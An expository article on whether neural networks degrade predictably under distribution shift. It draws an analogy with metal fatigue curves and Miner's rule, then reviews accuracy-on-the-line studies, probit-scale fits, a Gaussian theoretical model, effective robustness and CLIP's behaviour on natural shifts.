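# Do neural networks fail predictably when their data change? Empirical regularities of degradation under distribution shift

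## What a fatigue curve predicts, and what distribution shift is

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Its output depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training changes step by step until the outputs match the right answers in the examples as closely as possible. When the network is later used on data from a different hospital or make of camera than the examples came from, it usually makes more mistakes. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a network learned from and the data it receives later.

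Researchers have measured such losses for many networks and found patterns. For instance, accuracy on new data often rises and falls with accuracy on familiar data. But an engineer who wants to put a network into a car or a clinic needs to know beforehand how often it will fail there, and a pattern found afterwards may not help. Mechanical engineers have a similar problem with metal parts, which crack under repeated loads. They handle it with the fatigue curve, a measured relation between load and lifetime. The fatigue curve is an example of a failure law, a relation fitted on tests that predicts how often or when new units will fail under stated conditions, with known scatter and a known range of validity. Whether neural networks have a failure law depends on what a fatigue curve needs in order to work, so this section starts with metal fatigue.

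### The fatigue curve

Fatigue is damage that builds up in a material under repeated loads that would each be harmless alone. Roylance (2001), in *Fatigue*, an MIT course text, traces its modern study to August Wöhler, who worked for the German railways in the mid-nineteenth century and wanted to know why axles broke in service at loads well below what they should have withstood. A railway axle bends slightly under the carriage's weight, so each turn takes every spot on its surface from compression to tension and back, many thousands of times on a long journey.

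Stress is force per unit of area, and the stress range S is the gap between the highest and the lowest stress in one cycle. To measure a fatigue curve, a laboratory puts a test piece into a machine that swings the load between two fixed limits, and counts the cycles N until the piece breaks. It then does the same with fresh pieces at other stress ranges. Della Santa, Zorzi and Mehmanparast (2024), in *Comparison of S-N Curves from International Fatigue Design Standards*, describe the usual order: the laboratory starts at a high stress range and works downwards, and if a piece survives a very large number of cycles the operators may stop the test and record a "run-out". On logarithmic axes the failures lie near a straight line, which corresponds to a power law:

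N = C / S^m

Engineers fit the two constants, C and m, to the test results. The exponent m determines how steeply life falls as stress rises. For welded details in steel bridges, the American Institute of Steel Construction's *Steel Bridge Design Handbook* (2022) reports that the fitted exponents were so close to 3 for every type of detail that the design code uses 3 throughout. With m = 3, halving the stress range multiplies the life by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and raising it by 10% cuts the life by about a quarter.

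The constant C depends on the type of part. An earlier edition of the *Steel Bridge Design Handbook* (Mertz, 2012) compares two kinds of beam at a stress range of 100 megapascals. A rolled beam with an extra plate welded onto it lasts 1 million cycles on average, and a girder welded together from three plates lasts over 8 million. By the power law, a designer would have to halve the stress range in the first beam to make it last as long as the second.

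Before a bridge is built, its designer can use the curve in the other direction, starting with the life the bridge needs and working out the stress it may carry. Suppose 1,000 trucks a day will cross in one lane for 75 years, each causing one stress cycle. That makes 365 × 75 × 1,000, or about 27 million cycles. For a detail in the code's middle category, C, AISC's formula and constant then allow a stress range of roughly 37 megapascals.

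A fatigue curve describes a population of parts and is little help in predicting the life of any single one. Roylance estimates that producing a curve takes perhaps twenty test pieces at each of ten or so load levels, and a machine running at ten cycles a second needs 11.6 days to reach ten million cycles. Even so, lifetimes at the same stress can differ by orders of magnitude, largely because a small difference in strength between two pieces produces a large difference in life when the curve is flat. Designers therefore work from a line well below the middle of the data. AISC describes the American bridge curves as lower bounds at a 98% confidence limit, so most test pieces last longer than the curves predict.

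### Mixed loads and Miner's rule

A test machine repeats one load, while a bridge carries vans and heavy lorries in no particular order. Miner's rule handles the mixture by treating each cycle as using up a fixed fraction of the part's life. If a part would last N₁ cycles at one load and N₂ at another, and it has gone through n₁ and n₂ cycles of each, then failure should come when

n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ = 1

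and so on for further loads. Take a part that lasts 1,000,000 cycles at a light load and 100,000 at a heavy one. After 400,000 light cycles and 30,000 heavy cycles it has used up 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 of its life. What remains is enough for 300,000 more light cycles, or for 30,000 more heavy ones.

The rule ignores the order of the loads, which affects when a part fails. According to *A Low-Cycle Fatigue Life Prediction Method for a Drive Shaft*, engineers generally assume that early heavy loads speed up the damage from later light loads, while early light loads slow crack growth under later heavy ones. Tests on concrete rather than metal give an idea of the size of the effect. *A new fatigue damage model for pavement concrete beams* reports tests that used up a fifth of the expected life at each of two load levels, then ran every beam to failure at a third level. The five beams whose loads decreased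 from stage to stage failed at an average Miner sum of 0.74, compared with 1.16 for beams whose loads increased. Individual beams ranged from 0.51 to 1.44.

So a designer who trusted the rule could lose half the expected life in a bad case. Roylance considers the rule a useful approximation but advises scepticism, because damage often speeds up near the end as the surviving material takes over the load. An error of this size is tolerable when lifetimes themselves scatter by orders of magnitude, and a safety margin can cover it.

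### Fitted to tests, not deduced from physics

Engineers had these curves well before anyone understood what happens in a metal's microstructure during fatigue, as Roylance notes. Current practice is still largely statistical. In *Offshore wind support structures*, Bartsch, Röscher and colleagues (2026) derive design values from a European database of over 20,000 fatigue tests, using a straight-line regression on the logarithms of stress and life. The Paris law, which relates a crack's growth per cycle to a power of the stress intensity at its tip, also began as a correlation. Its exponent ranges from 3 for steel to 5 for titanium in the values Roylance lists.

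Physics-of-failure models start from the process that destroys a part, such as corrosion or the slow drift of metal atoms in a current-carrying wire, and use its equations to compute how long the part will last. IEEE's overview *Physics Of Failure* traces the approach to microelectronics in the 1960s, when engineers found that constant failure rates borrowed from actuarial science did not describe how semiconductor devices wear out. The Arrhenius model, for example, uses an exponential formula to describe how a heat-driven process speeds up with temperature, and the Coffin-Manson model covers solder joints that repeatedly heat up and cool down. These models can be extrapolated further than a curve alone because their equations give a reason for extrapolating. But an engineer must first identify the mechanism and still has to measure the constants.

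Neural networks have no comparable theory of how they fail. The history of fatigue suggests that this alone does not rule out a failure law for them, since the S-N curve was useful for decades with little support beyond test results. Without a theory, however, the evidence for such a law must come entirely from tests, and tests of metal have misled engineers more than once.

### Five requirements of a failure law

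The known failures of fatigue curves, together with their successes, show what such a law needs.

1. A severity measure has to exist before deployment. For fatigue this is the stress range, which a designer computes from the expected loads and the shape of the part. Where that computation is missing, the best curve is useless. In the 1970s, AISC recounts, welded bridges began to crack from a source that nobody had expected: small sideways distortions that strained narrow gaps in the steel next to stiffeners and cross-beams. Mertz writes that engineers can sometimes calculate a stress range for such cracks, but usually after the fact and with measurements on the bridge, because a designer is unlikely to see that the calculation is needed.

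2. The curve has to carry over to new units. A weld on a new bridge was never in the test machine, and the designer assumes that it belongs to the same family as welds that were. The choice of family matters a great deal. Bartsch and colleagues started from more than 4,700 tests of one general type of joint, the butt weld. For the 1,013 tests that passed their first filter the fitted exponent was about 2.5. For 41 tests on thick plates of one steel grade, all with the same welding process, it was 3.9, against the 3 that the European code prescribes. Halving the stress would multiply life by less than 6 on the first estimate and by nearly 15 on the second. The small set shows less scatter, though it also comes from only a few sources.

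3. The scatter has to be known. Without it an engineer cannot tell how far below the average curve to design. It also has to be known at the stress in question, since, as Della Santa and colleagues point out, lifetimes scatter more at low stress, where most structures spend their working lives.

4. The law needs a stated range of validity. Seawater shortens fatigue life, so offshore standards give different curves for steel in air, steel in seawater with electrical protection against rust, and steel that corrodes freely; ABS's *Guide for Fatigue Assessment of Offshore Structures* (2020) has separate parameters for each. Size is another limit. The early rules for welded bridges relied on small test pieces, which tend to overestimate the strength of large structures, and AISC counts this thin evidence among the reasons why so many bridges designed before about 1975 cracked. Codes now correct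 for thickness. The European formula lowers the permitted stress for a plate 100 millimetres thick by about a quarter, which at m = 3 means less than half the life. Bartsch and colleagues think this correction is probably too cautious, but nobody can put the full-sized steel foundation of an offshore wind turbine into a fatigue machine to check. The limits also move. *Some Background for the 2023 Revision of the Recommended Practice DNV-RP-C203* records that the offshore standard in its title has gone through regular revisions since 1998, as new data and experience with installed structures came in.

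5. The tests have to provoke the same mechanism as service does. Engineers often raise the temperature or the load to get a result in weeks instead of years, and then convert it to normal conditions. The conversion is only as good as the assumption that the part fails in the same way in both. Ultrasonic machines can run through cycles very fast in air, but Della Santa and colleagues warn against the shortcut for steel in seawater, because corrosion takes time however quickly the load cycles. They also cite experiments from 1999 in which Claude Bathias ran several alloys past ten million cycles. Many engineers had treated a piece that survived so long as safe for ever. Some of his still broke, and at low stress the cracks started inside the metal, whereas at high stress they started at the surface.

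The fifth requirement is the hardest to check, since a test that provokes the wrong mechanism can still produce a clean curve.

### Training data and accuracy

A network's training data are inputs, usually paired with labels, the right answers. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs learns from photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "dog". Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the network's output matches the label, so 9,000 right answers out of 10,000 is an accuracy of 90%. Engineers measure accuracy on examples kept out of training, so that a network cannot score well by remembering the answers.

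These test examples normally come from the same source as the training data. A source's distribution is the probability of each combination of input and label in that source. Data from the training source, or from a reference set that stands in for it, are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines distribution shift as a mismatch between the distribution of the training data and that of the data after deployment. According to the report, traditional machine learning assumes a single distribution that never changes, and its algorithms and theory break down when the distribution does change, as it inevitably does in real use.

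An ID test score is therefore a little like a fatigue test at one load level in dry air. It can be very precise without showing how the model performs on data from other distributions.

### Three kinds of shift

A source of data is a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and labels y, and it can change in three basic ways.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a network that learned to recognise stop signs from photographs taken in clear weather might receive photographs of stop signs under snow, which should still be labelled as stop signs. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of a label given the input, p(y | x), does not. The network fails because training did not constrain its behaviour on inputs like these.

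The frequency of the labels can also change. Suppose a program that diagnoses flu from symptoms is trained in winter, when half the patients have flu. It recognises 95% of the flu cases and correctly clears 70% of the other patients, so its accuracy is 82.5%. In summer, only one patient in twenty has flu. The program and the symptoms of flu are the same, but accuracy drops to about 71% because most patients now belong to the group on which the program does worse. This is called label shift, where p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. It is the easiest kind of shift to predict, because anyone who knows the two success rates and the new share of flu patients can calculate the loss in advance.

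In the third kind, concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels, p(y | x), changes. For example, a program learns to tell from a flat's size and address whether its rent is above 1,000 euros a month. Ten years later, rents have gone up, so many of the right answers are different. Checking the inputs alone would not reveal this, because the flats have the same sizes and addresses as before.

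Real shifts tend to mix these. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital that mainly treats military veterans or people from rural areas. These patients may differ in age and general health, which changes the images, and in how often they have the disease being diagnosed. Rare cases make this worse, because training achieves a low overall error rate partly by sacrificing accuracy on them. The error rate therefore rises if they become common.

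### Where the comparison with metal strains

A trained network's parameters stay fixed until someone trains it again, so it does not wear out with use. The number of cycles to failure in a fatigue curve therefore has no direct counterpart for networks, and a failure law for them would mostly have to predict the error rate under given conditions.

The failure rate depends on which inputs occur and how often. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the probability of safe behaviour as a sum over all inputs, each weighted by its probability in operation. He points out that nobody can fully characterise those probabilities for something as complex as automated driving. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation. A bridge engineer does not know future traffic exactly either, but can estimate it by counting and weighing trucks.

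A range of validity is easier to state than to enforce. The maker of a driver-assistance system may, for example, restrict it to motorways by day in good weather. The car must then detect whether it is within those limits, and the National Academies note that a learned detector will make errors of its own.

The comparison is most doubtful in its measure of severity. A researcher can make a synthetic shift by altering existing data, for instance by adding noise to photographs, then increase the noise and plot accuracy against it, as a laboratory plots fatigue life against stress. A natural shift arises from how the data were collected, such as in a new place or with new equipment, and has no equivalent setting to adjust. According to the National Academies, even a change in the weather often cannot be described by a set of simple alterations to an image.

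## The linear relation between accuracy on familiar and on new data

Researchers can hold a natural shift fixed and measure the accuracy of many different models on both ID and OOD data. In many experiments, the resulting pairs of accuracies lie close to a line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Researchers found it while investigating whether high scores on old test sets were still meaningful.

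### Two rebuilt test sets

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Its makers set aside 10,000 of them for testing, and by 2018 researchers had been comparing their models on those same images for almost ten years. Repeatedly choosing the design that scores best on a fixed test set may produce one that suits only those images. To check whether this had happened, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), matching the first as closely as they could.

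CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a larger collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords. The team traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and kept the 25 most common keywords for each class. Matching keywords matters because the most common one for the class "airplane" is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One researcher then picked about 9,000 candidates according to the original labelling instructions, and another removed the doubtful ones. The team drew about 2,000 images from the rest, keeping the original keyword proportions and excluding near-duplicates. They ran no model on the images until the set was complete.

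All 30 models did worse on the new images. Widely used networks fell from about 93% to about 85%, and the best one fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. But the ranking hardly changed. The best model stayed first, and most of the others moved by three places or fewer.

A year later the team repeated the experiment with ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), they collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the source of the original images, and limited the search to a similar upload period. As with the original dataset, paid online workers confirmed what each photograph showed. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which the paper equates with about five years of progress in the field. The best model on the original images dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, an early and influential network,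 dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and ranked 64th on both sets.

Recht and colleagues found that each extra point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. This rules out the most worrying kind of overfitting, in which newer designs gain less on new images than on old ones because researchers fitted them to the old test images. It does not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images equally. Chance cannot explain the losses, because with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point in either direction. The most likely remaining explanation is a small, unintended distribution shift that made the new images slightly harder, at least for the models. In a small CIFAR-10 experiment, the images hardest for the models did not significantly change average human accuracy.

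### The probit scale

In plain percentages, the fit for ImageNet was

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

This formula cannot hold at every level of accuracy, since it gives 0% on the new images for a model that scores 18% on the original ones. It fails for the weakest method tested, which predates deep networks. That method scored 35.1% on the original images and 24.1% on the new ones, whereas the formula gives about 19%.

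Recht and colleagues obtained better fits after rescaling both accuracies. The function Φ(z) gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a share back into a value. On this probit scale an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3. The step from 97.7% to 99.9% is therefore as long as the step from 50% to 84%. The relation becomes

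Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept

A straight line on probit-scaled axes, drawn through the ImageNet results of just two models, AlexNet and the best model, predicts 25% accuracy for the weakest method, about one point from the measured value.

For an illustration, take a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.45. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 1.15, subtracting 0.45 leaves 0.70, and Φ(0.70) is about 76%. The same steps for other models give:

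| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Loss in points | Errors multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 14 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 85% | 10 | 3 |
| 99% | 95% | 4 | 5 |

More accurate models lose fewer percentage points of accuracy on new data, but their error rates grow by a larger factor. Both effects appear in the CIFAR-10 results of 2018, where error rates about doubled for the simpler networks and tripled for some of the stronger ones. Whether a better model is also more robust therefore depends on whether robustness is measured by the points lost or by the factor. An engineer who has promised a certain failure rate will care about the factor.

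Why would the relation be straight on this scale? Recht and colleagues suggest a simple picture, which they do not claim is the true explanation. Every image has a difficulty τ, every model has a skill s, and the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy works out as

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

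Its probit value is then a linear function of skill. Since the same skill s appears in the formula for both test sets, one can eliminate it, which leaves a line with

slope = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and intercept = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

where 1 stands for the old test set and 2 for the new one. Harder images on average push the line down, and a wider spread of difficulty flattens it. The picture assumes that all models find the same images hard. It also has no way of measuring difficulty apart from the models' own mistakes.

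### More than 3,000 models

A rebuilt test set is a very mild shift, and the early evidence came mostly from similar kinds of network. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how far the pattern extends. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train many models independently on data from one distribution, with different architectures, training methods and amounts of data.
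2. Measure each model's accuracy on two test sets, one from the training distribution and one from a different distribution.
3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other, both on the probit scale.

They trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations. R² measures how well each line fits. It is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for, and it would be 1 if every model sat exactly on the line.

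| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set of 2018–19 (CIFAR-10.1) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set of 2019 (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Computer-drawn household objects | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
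| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models without pretraining | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result comes closest to a real application. The models learned from images taken up to 2013, and the OOD score was their accuracy on images taken at least three years later, in the region of the world where each did worst. The wildlife fits are looser. Cameras in different places differ in angle, lighting and background, and the score is macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones. For models without pretraining, the line explains only about half of the variation. On some other shifts, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found no clear line.

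Older theory does not account for such precise lines. Its typical result is a bound of the form

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d

where d is a distance between the two distributions. Such a bound can guarantee that OOD accuracy is predictable only where it nearly equals ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues found accuracies that were far apart and still predictable. They put this as a conjecture: for shifts like those to the rebuilt test sets or the later satellite images, the line gives the OOD accuracy of any model to within one percentage point, provided that training used only the ID data and simply minimised the average error.

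R² alone does not test whether the line predicts the accuracy of new models, because it measures how well the line fits the models used to determine it. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 set allows a small test. In 2018 the best model scored 97.1% on the original images and 93.0% on the new ones, and a much weaker model scored 85.6% and 73.1%. The probit line through these two models has a slope of 1.03 and an intercept of −0.48. The 2019 paper added a stronger model that scored 98.4% on the original images. The line predicts 95.8% for this model on the new images, and its measured accuracy was 95.5%. The straight-line fit in percentages published in 2018 predicts 93.9%.

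### Moving along the line

Miller and colleagues then varied one aspect of training at a time, again with CIFAR-10. They changed the size of the models and the settings of the training algorithm. They also tested networks during training, after every pass through the data, and trained models on random subsets containing from 80% down to 1% of the training images. Each change affected ID accuracy, but the models stayed on the line from the main experiment, with an R² of 0.99. The same held for the satellite images, the household objects, the artificial fog and CINIC-10.

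If a large network that has trained for a short time and a small one that has finished training have the same ID accuracy, their OOD accuracy will be nearly the same too. Even methods that have little in common with neural networks fall on the line, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training images most similar to the new one and copies their label. Model size, training time and choice of method affect OOD accuracy only to the extent that they affect ID accuracy. Pretraining on other data, however, moves models off the line in some of the experiments.

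Miller and colleagues show that randomizing some of a model's answers can move it off the line, so the linear relation is not a mathematical necessity. The model in the example above has 90% ID and 76% OOD accuracy on a task with ten classes. Replacing a random half of its answers with random guesses, which are right one time in ten, lowers its ID accuracy to 50% and its OOD accuracy to 43%. The line predicts only 33% OOD accuracy for a model with 50% ID accuracy, so the altered model is ten points above it. Nobody would use such a model, but it shows that the pattern depends on how people actually train models, so a new training method could break it.

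### A Gaussian model of the line

The skill-and-difficulty picture starts from abstract quantities. Miller and colleagues instead describe artificial data and derive the line from them.

The data have two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers. Inputs labelled +1 are normally distributed around a centre μ and those labelled −1 around −μ, both with standard deviation σ in every direction.

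The models are linear classifiers. Each has a list of weights θ, adds up the weighted inputs, and answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its accuracy satisfies

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)

The right-hand side is the distance from the centre of the cloud to the classifier's boundary, measured in standard deviations. In this setting the probit scale follows from the geometry.

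Now the data shift. The centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation changes from σ to γσ. Putting the new values into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every model. The second term depends on the model, since it measures how far the weights point along the random direction Δ. The training data contain no information about Δ, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In the paper's simulation, with 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.03, the slope is 0.7 and a typical deviation from the line is 0.05 on the probit scale, or at most about two points of accuracy. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests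 followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

The argument depends on Δ being independent of the model's weights. An adversary who knows those weights can choose Δ to point against them, and the model's accuracy on the new data then falls far below the line.

Real data vary more in some directions than in others. A covariance matrix Σ records how much the inputs vary in each direction and which of them vary together. With it, the probit value of a classifier's accuracy becomes θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ). If the shift multiplies Σ by a constant k, it divides every model's probit value by √k, so the relation between probit values on familiar and new data stays linear. If the shift adds equal noise in every direction, the factor depends on the model's weights, and the relation is no longer linear unless the original data varied equally in every direction.

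Suppose, for example, that one feature averages +1.28 in the first class and −1.28 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A second feature is a tenth the size, averaging +0.128 and −0.128 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses only the large feature and one that uses only the small feature both reach 90% accuracy.

- Multiply both variances by 1.25, and both classifiers fall to 87%.
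- Add noise with a variance of 0.25 to each feature instead. The variance of the large feature rises from 1 to 1.25, so its classifier again falls to 87%. The variance of the small feature rises from 0.01 to 0.26, and its classifier falls to 60%.

The ID test could not have distinguished these two classifiers. Regularisation, a training technique that keeps weights small, helps against this kind of added noise because it makes models rely less on such tiny features.

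Miller and colleagues tested the idea on photographs. When they added independent noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the fit was poor, with an R² of 0.44. When they added noise with the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance matters, since they based the experiment on the theory and got the result they expected.

The theory still explains little about real shifts. It predicts a line with a slope but no intercept, whereas the line for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set has a slope close to 1 and differs from the line of equal accuracy almost entirely by its intercept. The theory also does not explain why artificial fog gives a clean line. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that neither their model nor the earlier ones can be used to predict which real shifts will produce a clean line. Later work, such as *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in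 Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025), again studies linear classifiers on Gaussian data.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have re-examined this pattern since 2021. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each benchmark they examined. On the full test sets, ID and OOD accuracy were again positively correlated, with a correlation of 0.89 for wildlife photographs from a new camera location and 0.86 for chest X-rays from a new hospital system. These correlations correspond to R² values of 0.79 and 0.74, a much looser fit than for the rebuilt test sets. Averaging over each full test set also conceals large groups of images for which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy.

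Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading benchmarks show accuracy on the line, but they consider this a defect of the benchmarks. They argue that the test sets leave out the harmful case, in which a feature that helped during training later misleads the model. If they are right, the line partly reflects which shifts researchers have chosen to collect. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) assumes the relation holds, so it subtracts the effect of ID performance before comparing OOD results.

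The clearest disagreement comes from *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025), which tested 3,000 variants of the vision transformer, a common type of image network, on eight shifted versions of ImageNet. ID accuracy was a poor guide to the ranking on all but the mildest of the eight shifts. On average, the ID accuracies of the models compared spanned only 1.39 points, while the OOD accuracies spanned 3.8 points, and nearly 12 in the most extreme case.

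The narrow range explains part of this. If models can deviate from the line by a point, those that differ by little more than a point in ID accuracy can easily swap ranks, even when the line is sound. The variants also took their weights from three large parent networks, whereas Miller and colleagues trained their models independently. And the makers of one of the eight test sets kept only the images that were hardest for models, which makes it closer to an adversary's choice than to a random direction. Still, a 12-point spread is hard to dismiss as noise around a line. Ho and colleagues trace much of the variation to one design choice, the length of the list of numbers that represents each image patch. Networks with longer lists usually did better on shifted data. So architecture can matter beyond its effect on ID accuracy, at least on strong shifts. The line will therefore be of little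 help to a developer choosing among a few similar, highly tuned models like those Ho and colleagues studied.

The pattern also depends on how performance is measured. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data from several sources in which the link between source and label changes after training. Over five training runs with different random seeds, accuracy in the group where a model does worst showed no strong correlation between ID and OOD data. Five runs are few, but a safety engineer would often want to know about the worst group, and that can't be read from a line fitted to average accuracy.

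### What the line predicts

*Data Curation Matters* (2025), a paper on tabular data, points out that using the line requires a model's ID accuracy and the line's slope and intercept. The ID accuracy is easy to measure, but the slope and intercept have to come from models already tested on labelled data from the new distribution.

These constants apply to only one shift, and a small change in the data can alter them. Recht and colleagues assembled three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, differing only in how readily online workers had recognised the pictures. In the set that best matched the original, 73% of the workers on average had selected each image, and accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. With 85% agreement it fell by 3.2 points, and with 93% it rose by 2.1. Each set showed a good linear fit, but the lines differed. Applying the line from the last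 set to the first would have given an error of about 14 points, although the website, classes and labelling procedure were the same. Miller and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect that shifts similar to a known one will also show a line, but they do not claim that it will be the same line.

So the line can predict how a new model will perform under a shift that has already been measured, but an engineer about to deploy a model usually faces a shift that nobody has measured. In terms of metal fatigue, the line meets the requirement that results carry over to new units, within the family of models for which it holds. But fitting the line is like testing hundreds of alloys at a single load. The tests show which alloys last longer at that load, but they can't predict how long the alloys would last at another.

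Even under a known shift, the line often saves little work, because anyone with enough labelled data from the new setting to fit it can usually test the model on those data directly. The line is more useful when the labelled data are unavailable, for instance because they belong to a hospital that published results for older models but cannot share its images. It also helps developers choose between models. If they have reason to expect a line with a positive slope, the model with the best ID accuracy is also the most likely to do best in the new setting, and they can choose it without knowing the exact slope or the intercept.

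## Effective robustness and the role of pretraining data

Some models lie above the line, which means that they lose less accuracy on new data than other models with the same ID accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this advantage effective robustness. If β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x, then

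effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

If a line predicts 76% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy and 85% for a model with 95%, then a model that scores 90% ID and 85% OOD has an effective robustness of 9 points. It loses only 5 points on the new data, where models of its ID accuracy usually lose 14. A model that scores 95% ID and 85% OOD has an effective robustness of zero, because the line predicts exactly this result. It also beats an ordinary 90% model by 9 points OOD, but only because it is better at the task in general.

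Taori and colleagues define relative robustness as a model's OOD accuracy after some change to the model minus its OOD accuracy before. They argue that a useful technique must improve both relative and effective robustness, because effective robustness alone is easy to get. For instance, the model with half its answers randomised rose above the line while getting much worse on new data. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images with tiny pixel changes computed to mislead it, has a similar effect. On a test that takes each model's worst answer among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for one common network design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on that test by 8.5 points on average.

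### 204 models under 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. They fitted the lines to 78 standard models and checked which of the other models lay above them. Researchers had tried to make many of these other models more robust, for instance by training them on distorted or restyled images.

These techniques often worked on synthetic shifts but rarely on natural ones. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to image corruptions such as noise and blur had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set of 2019. For adversarial pixel changes, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as altered brightness, better predicted robustness to natural shifts, but models trained on those corruptions still gained little on the natural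 test sets. Average accuracy on corrupted images is therefore a poor quick substitute for testing on natural shifts.

One exception was ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions of ImageNet's objects, such as paintings and sculptures. On this test set, combining two techniques that distort the training images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. So synthetic training can help with a natural shift, though this result does not carry over to other test sets.

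More training data helped on several natural shifts, but not reliably. A network that Google had trained with 300 million additional images gained 1.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2; its accuracy fell by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. They concluded that larger and more diverse datasets were the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts, and that most of the accuracy drop remained even with a thousand times more data.

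Measuring effective robustness also requires a baseline that fits the data. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than that network score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while stronger models gain at least 8 points on it for each extra point on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit separate lines for models weaker and stronger than the ResNet-50, and several later studies leave this test set out.

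### CLIP

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a family of models that were much further above the line. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. One of its two networks turns images into lists of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks to make the lists for an image and its own caption more similar, and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar.

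A user can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot use. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and the program picks the class whose caption has the list of numbers most similar to the image's. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts by up to 75%. On ImageNet-V2, CLIP loses 6 percentage points of accuracy, compared with about 12 for most models trained on ImageNet.

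Adapting CLIP to ImageNet removes much of this advantage. OpenAI kept CLIP's image network and trained a simple classifier on its output, using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, whose images come from nearly the same source as ImageNet's, but fell by 4.7 points on renditions and by 3.8 points on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

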